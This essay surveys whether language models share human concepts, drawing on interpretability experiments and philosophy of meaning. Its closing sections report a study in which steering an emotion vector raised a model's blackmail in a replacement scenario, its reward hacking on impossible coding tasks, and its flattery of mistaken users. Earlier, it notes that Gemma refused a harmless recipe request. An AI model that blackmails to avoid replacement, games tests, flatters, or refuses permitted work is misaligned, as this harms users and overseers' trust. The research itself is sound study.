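A gardener calls a dandelion a weed, and a cook who picks the leaves for a salad calls it food. Nothing about the plant itself determines which concept is correct. If concepts depend on what their users want, creatures with different needs could live in the same world and sort it differently. Koepke and colleagues cite the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that each species has its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*, such as a tick's world of temperature differences or a bat's world of echoes. They also cite Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion even if it could talk. Training rewards a language model for predicting text and later for giving answers that people like, rather than for physical tasks such as weeding a garden.

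Defenders of convergence can reply that a system's purposes shape its concepts less when it has many of them. A system with one task can rely on whatever shortcut suits that task, but a system with thousands of tasks needs distinctions that are useful for most of them. Huh and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to such general systems, and concede that a program for predicting protein structures might have little in common with one for keeping a car in its lane. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, purposes could affect which parts of the world someone tries to predict, while the world determines which summaries connect those parts. A model that has to predict what gardeners write must learn which plants they pull up and why, so it can acquire the concept of a weed without sharing the gardeners' purpose.

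The reply works better for broad concepts that people use for many purposes and write about often than for finer distinctions. The vision model that matched cars by pose and the language model that matched them by make were both trained on general datasets, yet each kept the details that its training rewarded. The theorem doesn't remove this difficulty, because it assumes that both sides predict the same observations and divide them in the same way, and those choices can depend on purposes too. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that networks trained to predict the same environment showed signs of convergence, but that their architecture constrained it. Everyday labels are therefore a better first guess for a chatbot trained on human conversation than for a network that predicts how proteins fold.

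## The view that models have concepts people lack

If everyday labels fit a chatbot better than they fit a network that predicts how proteins fold, the protein network may well use concepts that nobody has named. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that chatbots use such concepts too. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and conclude that researchers need new words for what they find inside a model.

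### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt and colleagues picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. Their example of a machine concept outside the overlap comes from a 2016 match of the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol. The program may have recognised some general pattern on the board, but nobody has yet worked out what it was.

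Hewitt and colleagues also expect models and people to differ on the concepts they seem to share. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a label such as "sentiment-M", with the M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet found. They reject the reply that larger models will converge on human concepts, because they expect superhuman systems to widen the gap.

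One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words could express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions are hard to use. People who lacked the word "house" would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and couldn't form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". So they claim only that existing words can't express machine concepts briefly enough to be useful.

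Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and gives it an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token when the model starts processing it. The researchers put the word into prompts and pair each prompt with two responses, one that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts only the new embedding until the model favours the first kind of response, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

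In one experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in instructions such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Google's open model Gemma never met the length limits in the test when the instruction used "ensure", but it met them much more often with the new word.

Another word was meant to make responses more diverse. A stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote a series of different responses to each instruction, and the new word learned to call for the next one in the series instead of the one before. The test was to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Someone who guesses at random finds it within *n* guesses with probability

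1 − (8/9)ⁿ

which is 69% for 10 guesses and over 99% for 40. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses became more varied and its chance of success rose sharply.

Both experiments communicate a human concept to the model, and people can express both concepts in English. The experiments show that a new word can control a model where an ordinary instruction fails, but they don't show that the model has a concept people lack.

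In a third experiment, which went in the other direction, the researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they used this word to ask for "extremely good" responses, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was bad in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds. People can learn from this that Gemma rates refusals low, but they can say so in ordinary English.

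### What the new words mean to the model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. They measured how much of the distance between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples each word covered:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) ÷ (score of the examples − usual score)

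The average was 92%. The exception was a word for long answers, which closed only 36% of the gap.

The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant, although its training had included no descriptions of them. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as calling for "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, the researchers put them into prompts in place of the new words. Descriptions that another model had compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions closed 83% of the gap on average. Ordinary English therefore did nearly as well as the new words for these concepts, which is less surprising given that the researchers had chosen concepts they could describe in English.

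One result suggests a real difference between people and models. When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. The same phrase cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because the two models treat it as a request for brevity and people don't. People do have the concept of brevity, but they would not have guessed that "lack" expresses it.

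The team also trained a word for responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference response. With this word in the prompt, 67% of Gemma's responses qualified, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. People can define this concept exactly, and a computer can apply it, but a person reading two responses would struggle to tell which one Gemini assigns the higher probability.

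### Alien content and alien metasemantics

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever ask whether an AI system could have alien content, meaning content that people don't or can't express. Suppose people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and finds a factor common to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, which would only need a name. Or it might cut across categories like "disease" and "violence", so that people would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

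Even then, people would know that the system was sorting things by whether they have the factor. A harder case is an AI system that makes maps and keeps redesigning its conventions. It might end up combining distance, time and politics in a single scheme that nobody recognises as a map. Familiar wording does not guarantee familiar content either, since a system could use English sentences to express something that is neither true nor false.

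Alien metasemantics is a separate possibility from alien content. Semantics describes what expressions mean, and metasemantics describes the facts that make them mean it. On one well-known theory, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him. On another, what people mean depends on what they intend to communicate. If a language model has no intentions, other facts would have to determine what its sentences mean. Cappelen and Dever suggest that one such fact might be how the archive that supplied much of GPT-3's training text extracts and stores web pages. Unfamiliar facts like this could give a model ordinary human content, and the facts that determine human meaning could give it alien content.

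A proposed metasemantics has to show how the facts it picks out could support a role in the AI system similar to the one content has for people, who use it for things such as explaining actions and passing on information. Cappelen and Dever use this requirement to rule out arbitrary proposals. They imagine someone who insists that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because that is what quartz crystals in its upper left corner mean for rocks.

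What people use content for depends on how they live. They perceive their surroundings, keep track of particular objects and trade information. Cappelen and Dever connect this with Wittgenstein's remark about the talking lion, which they take to mean that a lion's form of life is too different from ours for communication. They are more hopeful, because lions resemble people in many relevant ways. An AI system plausibly has no appetites or fears, which makes it less like a person than a lion is. But people built it to draw distinctions they care about, such as between malignant and benign tumours. Cappelen and Dever therefore describe current systems as "fundamentally different, but not alien".

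They propose two ways of dealing with alien content where it occurs: finding a human concept that is close enough or plays a similar role, or adopting the alien concept. People could define "gloobish" as "has whatever feature the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy, but they would learn almost nothing from it. It would be better for "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, but that requires the right kind of connection with the system, and nobody knows what kind that is. This matters in practice because a rule against harming people can't guide a system that has no concept of harm or anything close to it.

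In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund replies that these examples differ too much to share a name. The factor that links patients, birds and weather resembles Goodman's "grue". It may be very hard to learn, but the word for it would still be an ordinary predicate, true of some things and not of others. Eklund calls a language alien only if its structure differs from ours. An alien language might build sentences from something other than names and predicates, or describe the world in sentences without truth conditions. He believes such languages are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument that they aren't.

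Eklund also warns that structure is hard to judge from appearances. "Socrates Plato", a sentence made of two names, looks alien, but a convention could make it mean that Socrates is identical to Plato. Conversely, a model's English might look ordinary but have an unfamiliar structure if the model processes language very differently from people, though Eklund stresses that this is speculation. He objects to Cappelen and Dever's willingness to ask what makes certain facts determine meaning, then what makes that so, and so on without end. He thinks one general theory of meaning could cover all languages, with narrower theories for particular ones.

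Eklund's distinction points to a limit on what most interpretability research could discover. A direction that reads high on some inputs and low on others works like a predicate. Such a feature could represent something as strange as "grue", but researchers would probably have to look beyond single directions to find content with an alien structure.

### A near miss in Othello

Before researchers conclude that a model's concept is strange, they have to rule out that they tried the wrong human concept. Researchers tried the wrong one with models that play Othello, a game in which Black and White take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the enclosed discs to their colour.

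In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small transformer to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the researchers could train probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes, which can combine activations in complicated ways, did much better than linear ones, so the model seemed to store the board in a complicated form.

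*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same model, but with probes that predicted whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. Linear probes for black, white and empty had reached at most 75.0% accuracy, and non-linear ones 98.7%. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6%. Always guessing the most common state of each square would have scored 61.8%.

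A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let ownership be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let turn be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, then

colour = ownership × turn

A linear probe can add a model's activations together but can't multiply them. If the model stores a disc's ownership and whose turn it is along separate directions, no single direction gives the disc's colour, but a non-linear probe can still compute it.

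Storing who owns each disc is also useful to the model. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that, to find the legal moves, a player needs to know only which discs are their own and which are the opponent's. A model that uses these concepts can apply one rule on every turn, instead of one for Black and another for White.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed by steering that the model uses the directions they found. They pushed its activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction to change the owner of a disc, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 tests, the model averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone.

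The model's concept was therefore an ordinary one that children use in board games, so when a label fits badly, a similar human concept may fit well. Researchers who had looked for a slightly different pair of concepts had found a complicated representation instead of this simple one. If they had tried only linear probes, they might have concluded that the model barely represented the board.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models learned the layout of the Othello board and developed very similar features for it. But "mine" and "yours" don't explain everything the original model does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may rely on a simpler clue that nobody has identified.

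### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can acquire a model's concepts comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero never saw a human game, but in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many close matches between its internal representations and human chess concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that had no such match.

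They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one can teach to someone else, who can then use it on a new problem. Their search had four steps.

1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. According to Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), 1,308 games yielded 3,974 such positions.
2. For each position, they looked for a direction that could explain AlphaZero's choice. The reading along this direction had to be at least as high at every step of the line of play that AlphaZero chose as in the lines it rejected, or at least as low if the plan was to avoid something. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which keeps most entries at zero.
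3. They tested whether each concept was teachable. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They tested whether each remaining concept was new, by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct its direction better than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27.1%.

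Of every 1,000 candidates, only 17 or 18 would survive both filters.

Four grandmasters (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four improved, by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

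Each test contained only 12 or 16 puzzles, so these gains amount to five, three, two and one additional correct answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the new puzzles may also have been easier. No grandmaster practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison, as the pupil networks did. The players may have learned the particular concepts or become better at guessing what AlphaZero would do.

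It is also uncertain how new the concepts were. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the detour "clever" and explained in ordinary chess terms how the advanced pawn became a weakness. Provoking a weakness with a bishop is a familiar idea. Schut and colleagues think the new element may have been a queen sacrifice that the weakness made possible several moves later. Schut concedes that judging novelty is partly subjective, because any complex new concept may be closely related to familiar ones such as sacrificing material.

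### Davidson's argument against untranslatable concepts

Davidson gave a general reason to doubt that anyone could have concepts completely beyond our reach. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he discusses the claim that people or cultures might organise the world through entirely different systems of concepts. He identifies such a system with a language, or a group of languages that translate into one another. A completely different system would then be a largely true language that we can't translate.

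Davidson argues that we don't understand what it would mean for a language to be true but untranslatable into ours. Our best account of truth consists of sentences like "*Schnee ist weiss* is true if and only if snow is white", which pair a sentence of the other language with its translation in ours. Without a translation, we don't understand the idea that the other language is true. Saying that the language organises the world doesn't help either. A language that organises things has to distinguish them, and if they are things we could recognise, we can begin to translate.

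Davidson also considers conceptual schemes that differ only in part. Suppose two friends watch a ketch, a type of two-masted boat, sail past, and one says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The speaker may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, which has its second mast further back, or he may use the word "yawl" for boats like this one. To decide, his friend has to assume that they agree about most other things. Davidson holds that there is no general way to settle whether a disagreement is about concepts or about facts.

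Cappelen and Dever offer two replies to Davidson's 1974 argument. First, people might recognise that an AI system is classifying things intelligently even if none of their own categories match the system's. Second, Davidson's method of interpretation requires a speaker with beliefs and desires, which an AI system may not have. Eklund also denies that the argument rules out alien languages.

The first reply counts against the claim that every concept must have a ready translation, but Davidson mainly argued against the idea of a whole conceptual scheme that can't be translated. An observer who sees an AI system classify patients, birds and weather already shares those concepts with it. The second reply is risky because, if nothing in a system resembles belief or desire, a follower of Davidson can say that the system has no concepts, rather than alien ones.

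Davidson's point about partial differences applies to AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues suggest that the program gives less weight to material than people do and more to space and active pieces. It may have a different concept of a good position, or it may have the same concept and different beliefs about which positions are good. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these descriptions.

### Concepts without a word and concepts beyond learning

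The claim that models have concepts people lack can mean that people have the concept but no single word for it, that they don't have it but could learn it, or that they could never learn it. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly.

Concepts without a word are easy to find. "Disc belonging to the player about to move" had no word until researchers called it "mine", and anyone can form more such concepts by combining ordinary descriptions. Naming such a concept saves time but doesn't give people a concept they lacked.

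The AlphaZero study gives some evidence that people can learn new concepts from a model. The small tests and the missing comparison make this uncertain, and the grandmasters may have learned to use old concepts in new situations. The players were also a special case. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what lies just beyond their current ability. World-class players are the most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's ideas, and an amateur shown the same puzzles might have learned nothing.

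None of these experiments shows that a model has a concept people could never learn. The candidates that the AlphaZero filter removed aren't examples, because the filter tested a neural network rather than people and was also meant to remove directions that applied to only one position. A person's failure to learn a concept is also weak evidence, since more examples or more time might help. Hewitt and colleagues say people will not be able to reason about adversarial examples, in which a meaningless change to a prompt drastically alters a model's response. But what the model responds to in these cases may be an accident of its training rather than a concept.

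Evidence for an unlearnable concept would be hard to recognise. Researchers would need to show that a direction influences a model's behaviour systematically, rather than being noise, and that people can't understand the pattern. The better they could explain the pattern, the less reason there would be to think people couldn't understand it. The concept of what Gemini assigns high probability to comes closest to being unlearnable, since people understand its definition but need a computer to apply it.

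### Whether a new word avoids the need for shared reactions

Researchers coin a new word to avoid assuming that a model's concept is the same as theirs, but coining it doesn't settle how to apply it to new cases. If they define "sentiment-M" as whatever makes a certain neuron fire, the word is like the easy version of "gloobish", and every firing is correct by definition. Wittgenstein raises a similar problem in remark 258 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where someone writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation occurs. Wittgenstein argues that it makes no sense to speak of using "S" correctly when the only standard is what seems right to the writer.

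Researchers could instead explain "sentiment-M" with examples, but readers would then have to extend the examples to new cases in the same way, as with any other word. This may be even harder with a new word, since people have had no practice using it together.

Like Wittgenstein's pupil, a person can follow examples of a concept and then continue differently, as one grandmaster did with an AlphaZero concept. The grandmaster studied a puzzle in which AlphaZero was a pawn down and advanced on the king's side instead of trying to win the pawn back. The grandmaster understood the plan and described it well. In a later puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero again gained space instead of recovering material, this time by advancing a pawn to a4. The grandmaster considered the move but rejected it because the opponent could keep the extra material.

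The same problem arises when people teach models new words. Hewitt and colleagues count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful. That test is reasonable for a word that controls the length of an answer, but too weak for a word like "deception-M". A developer could tell from the name that the feature may not fire on everything people call deception, but she would still have to find out which cases it misses.

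## The view that causal role fixes what a feature means

A developer who doubts the label "deception" can look at what makes the feature fire and what the model does as a result. Together these make up the feature's causal role, which many philosophers of mind think determines what an internal state represents. On this view, "deception" is the right label if attempts to mislead make the feature fire and the model then responds as a person would if they knew someone was lying, for instance by giving less weight to whatever the speaker says next. Whether the model shares people's instincts or upbringing matters only if it changes these causes and effects.

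Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds two principles in most theories of what internal states represent. Under the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with in the relevant conditions. Under the use principle, what it represents depends on the processing and behaviour it causes. Researchers rely on the information principle when they train probes and on the use principle when they steer a model. According to Chalmers, many people believe that neither principle is enough alone. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. The use principle works better for those, but it often fails to settle which of several meanings a state has.

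### The disjunction problem

If a feature represented whatever makes it fire, it could never be wrong. A dog feature that also fires on some wolves would represent "dog or wolf", so its firing on a wolf would be correct. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains it with a fox that someone takes for a dog. A theory that counts this as a mistake must explain why the person's mental state doesn't mean "dog or fox", and it can't assume that the state means "dog", since that is what it has to explain.

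One proposal counts only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This excludes the wolf seen at dusk. If the feature still fires on wolves in daylight, perhaps it represents the dog family. But the proposal doesn't settle whether the state represents the dog or its image on the retina (or, for a model, the pixels), a difficulty Davidson raised with the example of the child and the table. It also doesn't settle whether the state means "dog" or "dog in good light".

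Fodor's own solution was that wolves set off the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped setting it off, wolves would stop too, but not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no general agreement on this or any other solution, and a recurring complaint is that the proposals tacitly rely on facts about meaning.

### Function and use

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes another family of answers, in which content depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that produce or use a representation. Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first such theories in 1984, distinguished a signal's producer from its consumer. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter on this approach, applies her distinction to monkeys that have different alarm calls for different predators. The monkeys run into the trees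 when they hear one call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. The first call means "leopard" because running into a tree is the right response to a leopard. The listener's response fixes the meaning, even if the caller sometimes makes the call for the wrong animal.

In a language model, earlier layers compute a feature's activation, and later layers use it. Suppose a feature labeled "dog" fires on a story about a wolf, and later layers then make "leash", "bark" and "vet" more likely as next words. Those predictions suit dogs but not wolves, so the feature represents dogs and its firing here is an error. If later layers only make "fur" and "teeth" more likely, the predictions suit wolves and dogs equally well, and "dog-like animal" is the better label. Telling these cases apart requires tracing what later layers do with the activation, because the feature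 could fire on the same texts in both.

How a state is used doesn't always settle what it represents. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a state in toads that fires at small, dark, moving objects and helps them catch flies. The philosopher Karen Neander argues that it represents small, dark, moving objects, because its function is to respond to them. A philosopher who reasons as in the case of the alarm calls would say that it represents food, because snapping is the right response only to something edible. The two agree about all the state's causes and effects but disagree about what it represents.

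Theories of function also have to say where functions come from. If they come only from evolution, language models have none. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" has the person's causal organisation but no history, so on a strictly historical theory his states represent nothing. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's reply. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they acquire some once feedback from his surroundings stabilises successful behaviour. He thinks learning and design can give states functions, as evolution can. This fits Mollo and Millière's argument that training gives a model's internal states functions.

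Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that, contrary to what a sceptic may say, training a model only to predict text doesn't show that its features have the function of tracking words and not the world, because the aim of a process doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things as a means to that end. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a given feature tracks dogs or only the word "dog".

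### From Karl to a neural network

Even a perfect label for every feature would leave out much of what people want to know about a model. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". If it represents that a war breaks out, it could believe this, want it or suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers wants interpretability research to aim at such states, which philosophers call propositional attitudes because each combines an attitude, such as belief or desire, with a proposition.

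In a 1973 paper, the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter who starts from scratch could work out a person's beliefs and meanings from behaviour alone, a task he called radical interpretation. David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version in which the interpreter knows all the facts about a man named Karl as a physical system, including what happens in his brain, and has to "solve for the rest", which is what Karl believes, desires and means. If two systems always give the same answers, one by calculating them and the other by looking them up in an enormous table, Davidson's interpreter has to treat them alike, but Lewis's may conclude that only the first is reasoning.

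Chalmers extends Lewis's task to computational facts. For a neural network, these include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its surroundings. Developers have nearly all the computational facts about their models, whereas nobody has the physical facts about a living Karl. Chalmers proposes that developers build a "thought logger", which would list a system's attitudes as they arise. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. He allows for "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

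Current methods fall well short of this. In one experiment, researchers changed a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when completing a sentence that began "Rome has a tower called", it did not supply the Eiffel Tower. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would have made the connection in both directions, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

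Even with more facts, an interpreter must make assumptions about the subject. Herrmann and Levinstein recall that Davidson and Lewis both relied on a principle of charity. Davidson's interpreter assumes that the subject is mostly right. Lewis's interpreter ascribes to the subject the errors that the interpreter would have made, or should have made, with the same evidence and training. So the interpreter can get from physical facts to beliefs only by using a human standard of what is sensible to believe.

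### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein turn these ideas into four conditions that an internal representation of truth should meet to count as a belief. Each condition is a matter of degree.

1. Accuracy. The representation is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Like an interpreter abroad, researchers should start with the equivalent of whether it is raining, not with monetary policy.
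2. Coherence. If the model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it represents "Paris is not in France" as false. Rewording a sentence makes no difference, and the representation also covers combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
3. Uniformity. The same method of reading the representation works for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
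4. Use. The model relies on the representation to decide what to write.

Accuracy and coherence aren't enough to show that a feature represents truth, because properties such as "true and easy to verify online" meet both criteria nearly as well, and some probes for truth failed on sentences containing "not". How the model uses a feature helps narrow down what it represents. For example, researchers could push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper into the rain instead of an umbrella, it was relying on the representation they changed.

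Use is also the hardest condition to test. For grammar, the right effect is obvious. If researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely than "are" as the next word. But the effect of a belief depends on the rest of the system. True beliefs help both an honest adviser and a liar, though the liar will say something quite different. A change in the output also doesn't show whether the model believes the altered claim or merely accepts it for the conversation.

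Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity for a different reason, a practical one, because researchers could hardly use a representation that had to be found again for every topic. They admit that a model could track truth in a separate way for each subject and would then, in some sense, have beliefs. So the condition concerns what interpreters need more than the causal role of belief.

Jacqueline Harding had earlier proposed similar conditions for grammatical representations: the activations carry information about a property, the model uses that information, and the activations could misrepresent the property. She includes the last condition because she thinks representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. Herrmann and Levinstein find this condition redundant for belief, since anything that marks sentences as true can mark the wrong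 ones. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also omits it, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything.

### Exchanging one state for another

To test a claim about how a network uses a feature precisely, researchers can write down the algorithm they think the network carries out and check whether its internal states play the corresponding roles. This approach is called causal abstraction, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks. On this account, a network carries out an algorithm if changing one of its internal states has the same effect as changing the matching quantity in the algorithm.

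Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. We hypothesize that it first computes a + b, stores the sum along a certain direction, and then adds c. An interchange intervention tests this in three steps.

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It answers 6.
2. Run it on 4, 6 and 9, and record the reading along the direction. If the hypothesis is right, this reading stands for 4 + 6 = 10.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the reading with the recorded one.

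Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers want to test whether it follows an algorithm that computes a + b, stores the sum along a particular direction, and then adds c. They run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the value along that direction with its value from a run on 4, 6 and 9. If the network follows the algorithm, the answer should be 10 + 3 = 13. If the direction stored only a, the answer would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it stored b + c, the answer would be 1 + 6 + 9 = 16, and if the network didn't use it, the answer would still be 6. Researchers repeat the exchange with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's. A linear probe couldn't have settled the question, because it can recover a + b from a layer that stores a and b separately by doing the addition itself.

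Researchers could test the label "dog" the same way, by copying the feature's activation from a run on a story about a dog into a run on a story about a cat. If the label is right, "bark" should become more likely, while the owner's name and the setting stay the same. The test is informative only if researchers limit how they match activations to the proposed algorithm, because almost any algorithm would pass if the matching could be arbitrarily complicated.

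Researchers also often conclude more from an intervention than it supports. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If changing some activations changes how often a model refuses, the researchers have shown that these activations affect refusal on the prompts they tried. They have not shown that these activations are *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will survive a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training.

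### 171 emotions in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive attempt to establish the causal role of a family of human concepts in a model. The Anthropic team listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and looked for a direction for each in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They had the model write short stories in which a character felt a given emotion. With 12 stories on each of 100 topics, this came to 1,200 stories per emotion, or about 205,000 in all. The instructions ruled out the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey desperation through what characters did, said and thought. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, and then computed

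vector for an emotion = average over its stories − average over all emotions

They also removed from each vector the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues. In a large collection of other texts, each vector's readings were highest on passages that illustrated its emotion.

A vector made from stories might still respond only to typical words, such as "tears". To check this, the team changed only the number in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The reading for fear rose as the dose went from safe to dangerous. In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. The user sounded equally cheerful in both cases, but the higher dose raised the reading for "terrified" in the later layers, so the vector was not simply reflecting the user's mood.

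Sofroniew and colleagues next studied the model's preferences. They asked it to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. They then measured each emotion vector on the words that named each activity. Readings for "blissful" correlated with the scores at 0.71, and readings for "hostile" at −0.74.

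To test whether the vectors influence the choices, the team added them to the activations on the names of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that previously won half its contests would win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added. Across the 35 vectors the team tested, the size and direction of a vector's effect closely followed its original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

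These results meet both of Chalmers's principles, because the vectors carry information about the activities and affect the choices. It is less clear what "blissful" represents here. The researchers added the vector to the words for the activity, so the model may have treated formatting tables as a more delightful task. "Blissful" would then be part of how the model describes the activity, whereas a person's bliss is a state of the person.

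### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The team used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. In another scenario, the model has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It can admit that it can't, or it can reward hack by writing a program that uses a trick to pass the tests but fails on other lists. The table gives the results at a steering strength of 0.05, which is a twentieth of the typical size of an activation.

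| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In the example the team examined, the model steered towards "desperate" cheated, but its text showed no sign of emotion.

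The effects depended on the particular emotion, not just on whether it was pleasant or unpleasant. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Steering towards "angry" increased it at low strengths, but at high strengths the model announced the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning contained fewer moral doubts. In conversations with users who held false beliefs, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more inclined to flatter them, and subtracting these vectors made it harsher.

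### How far this earns the word "emotion"

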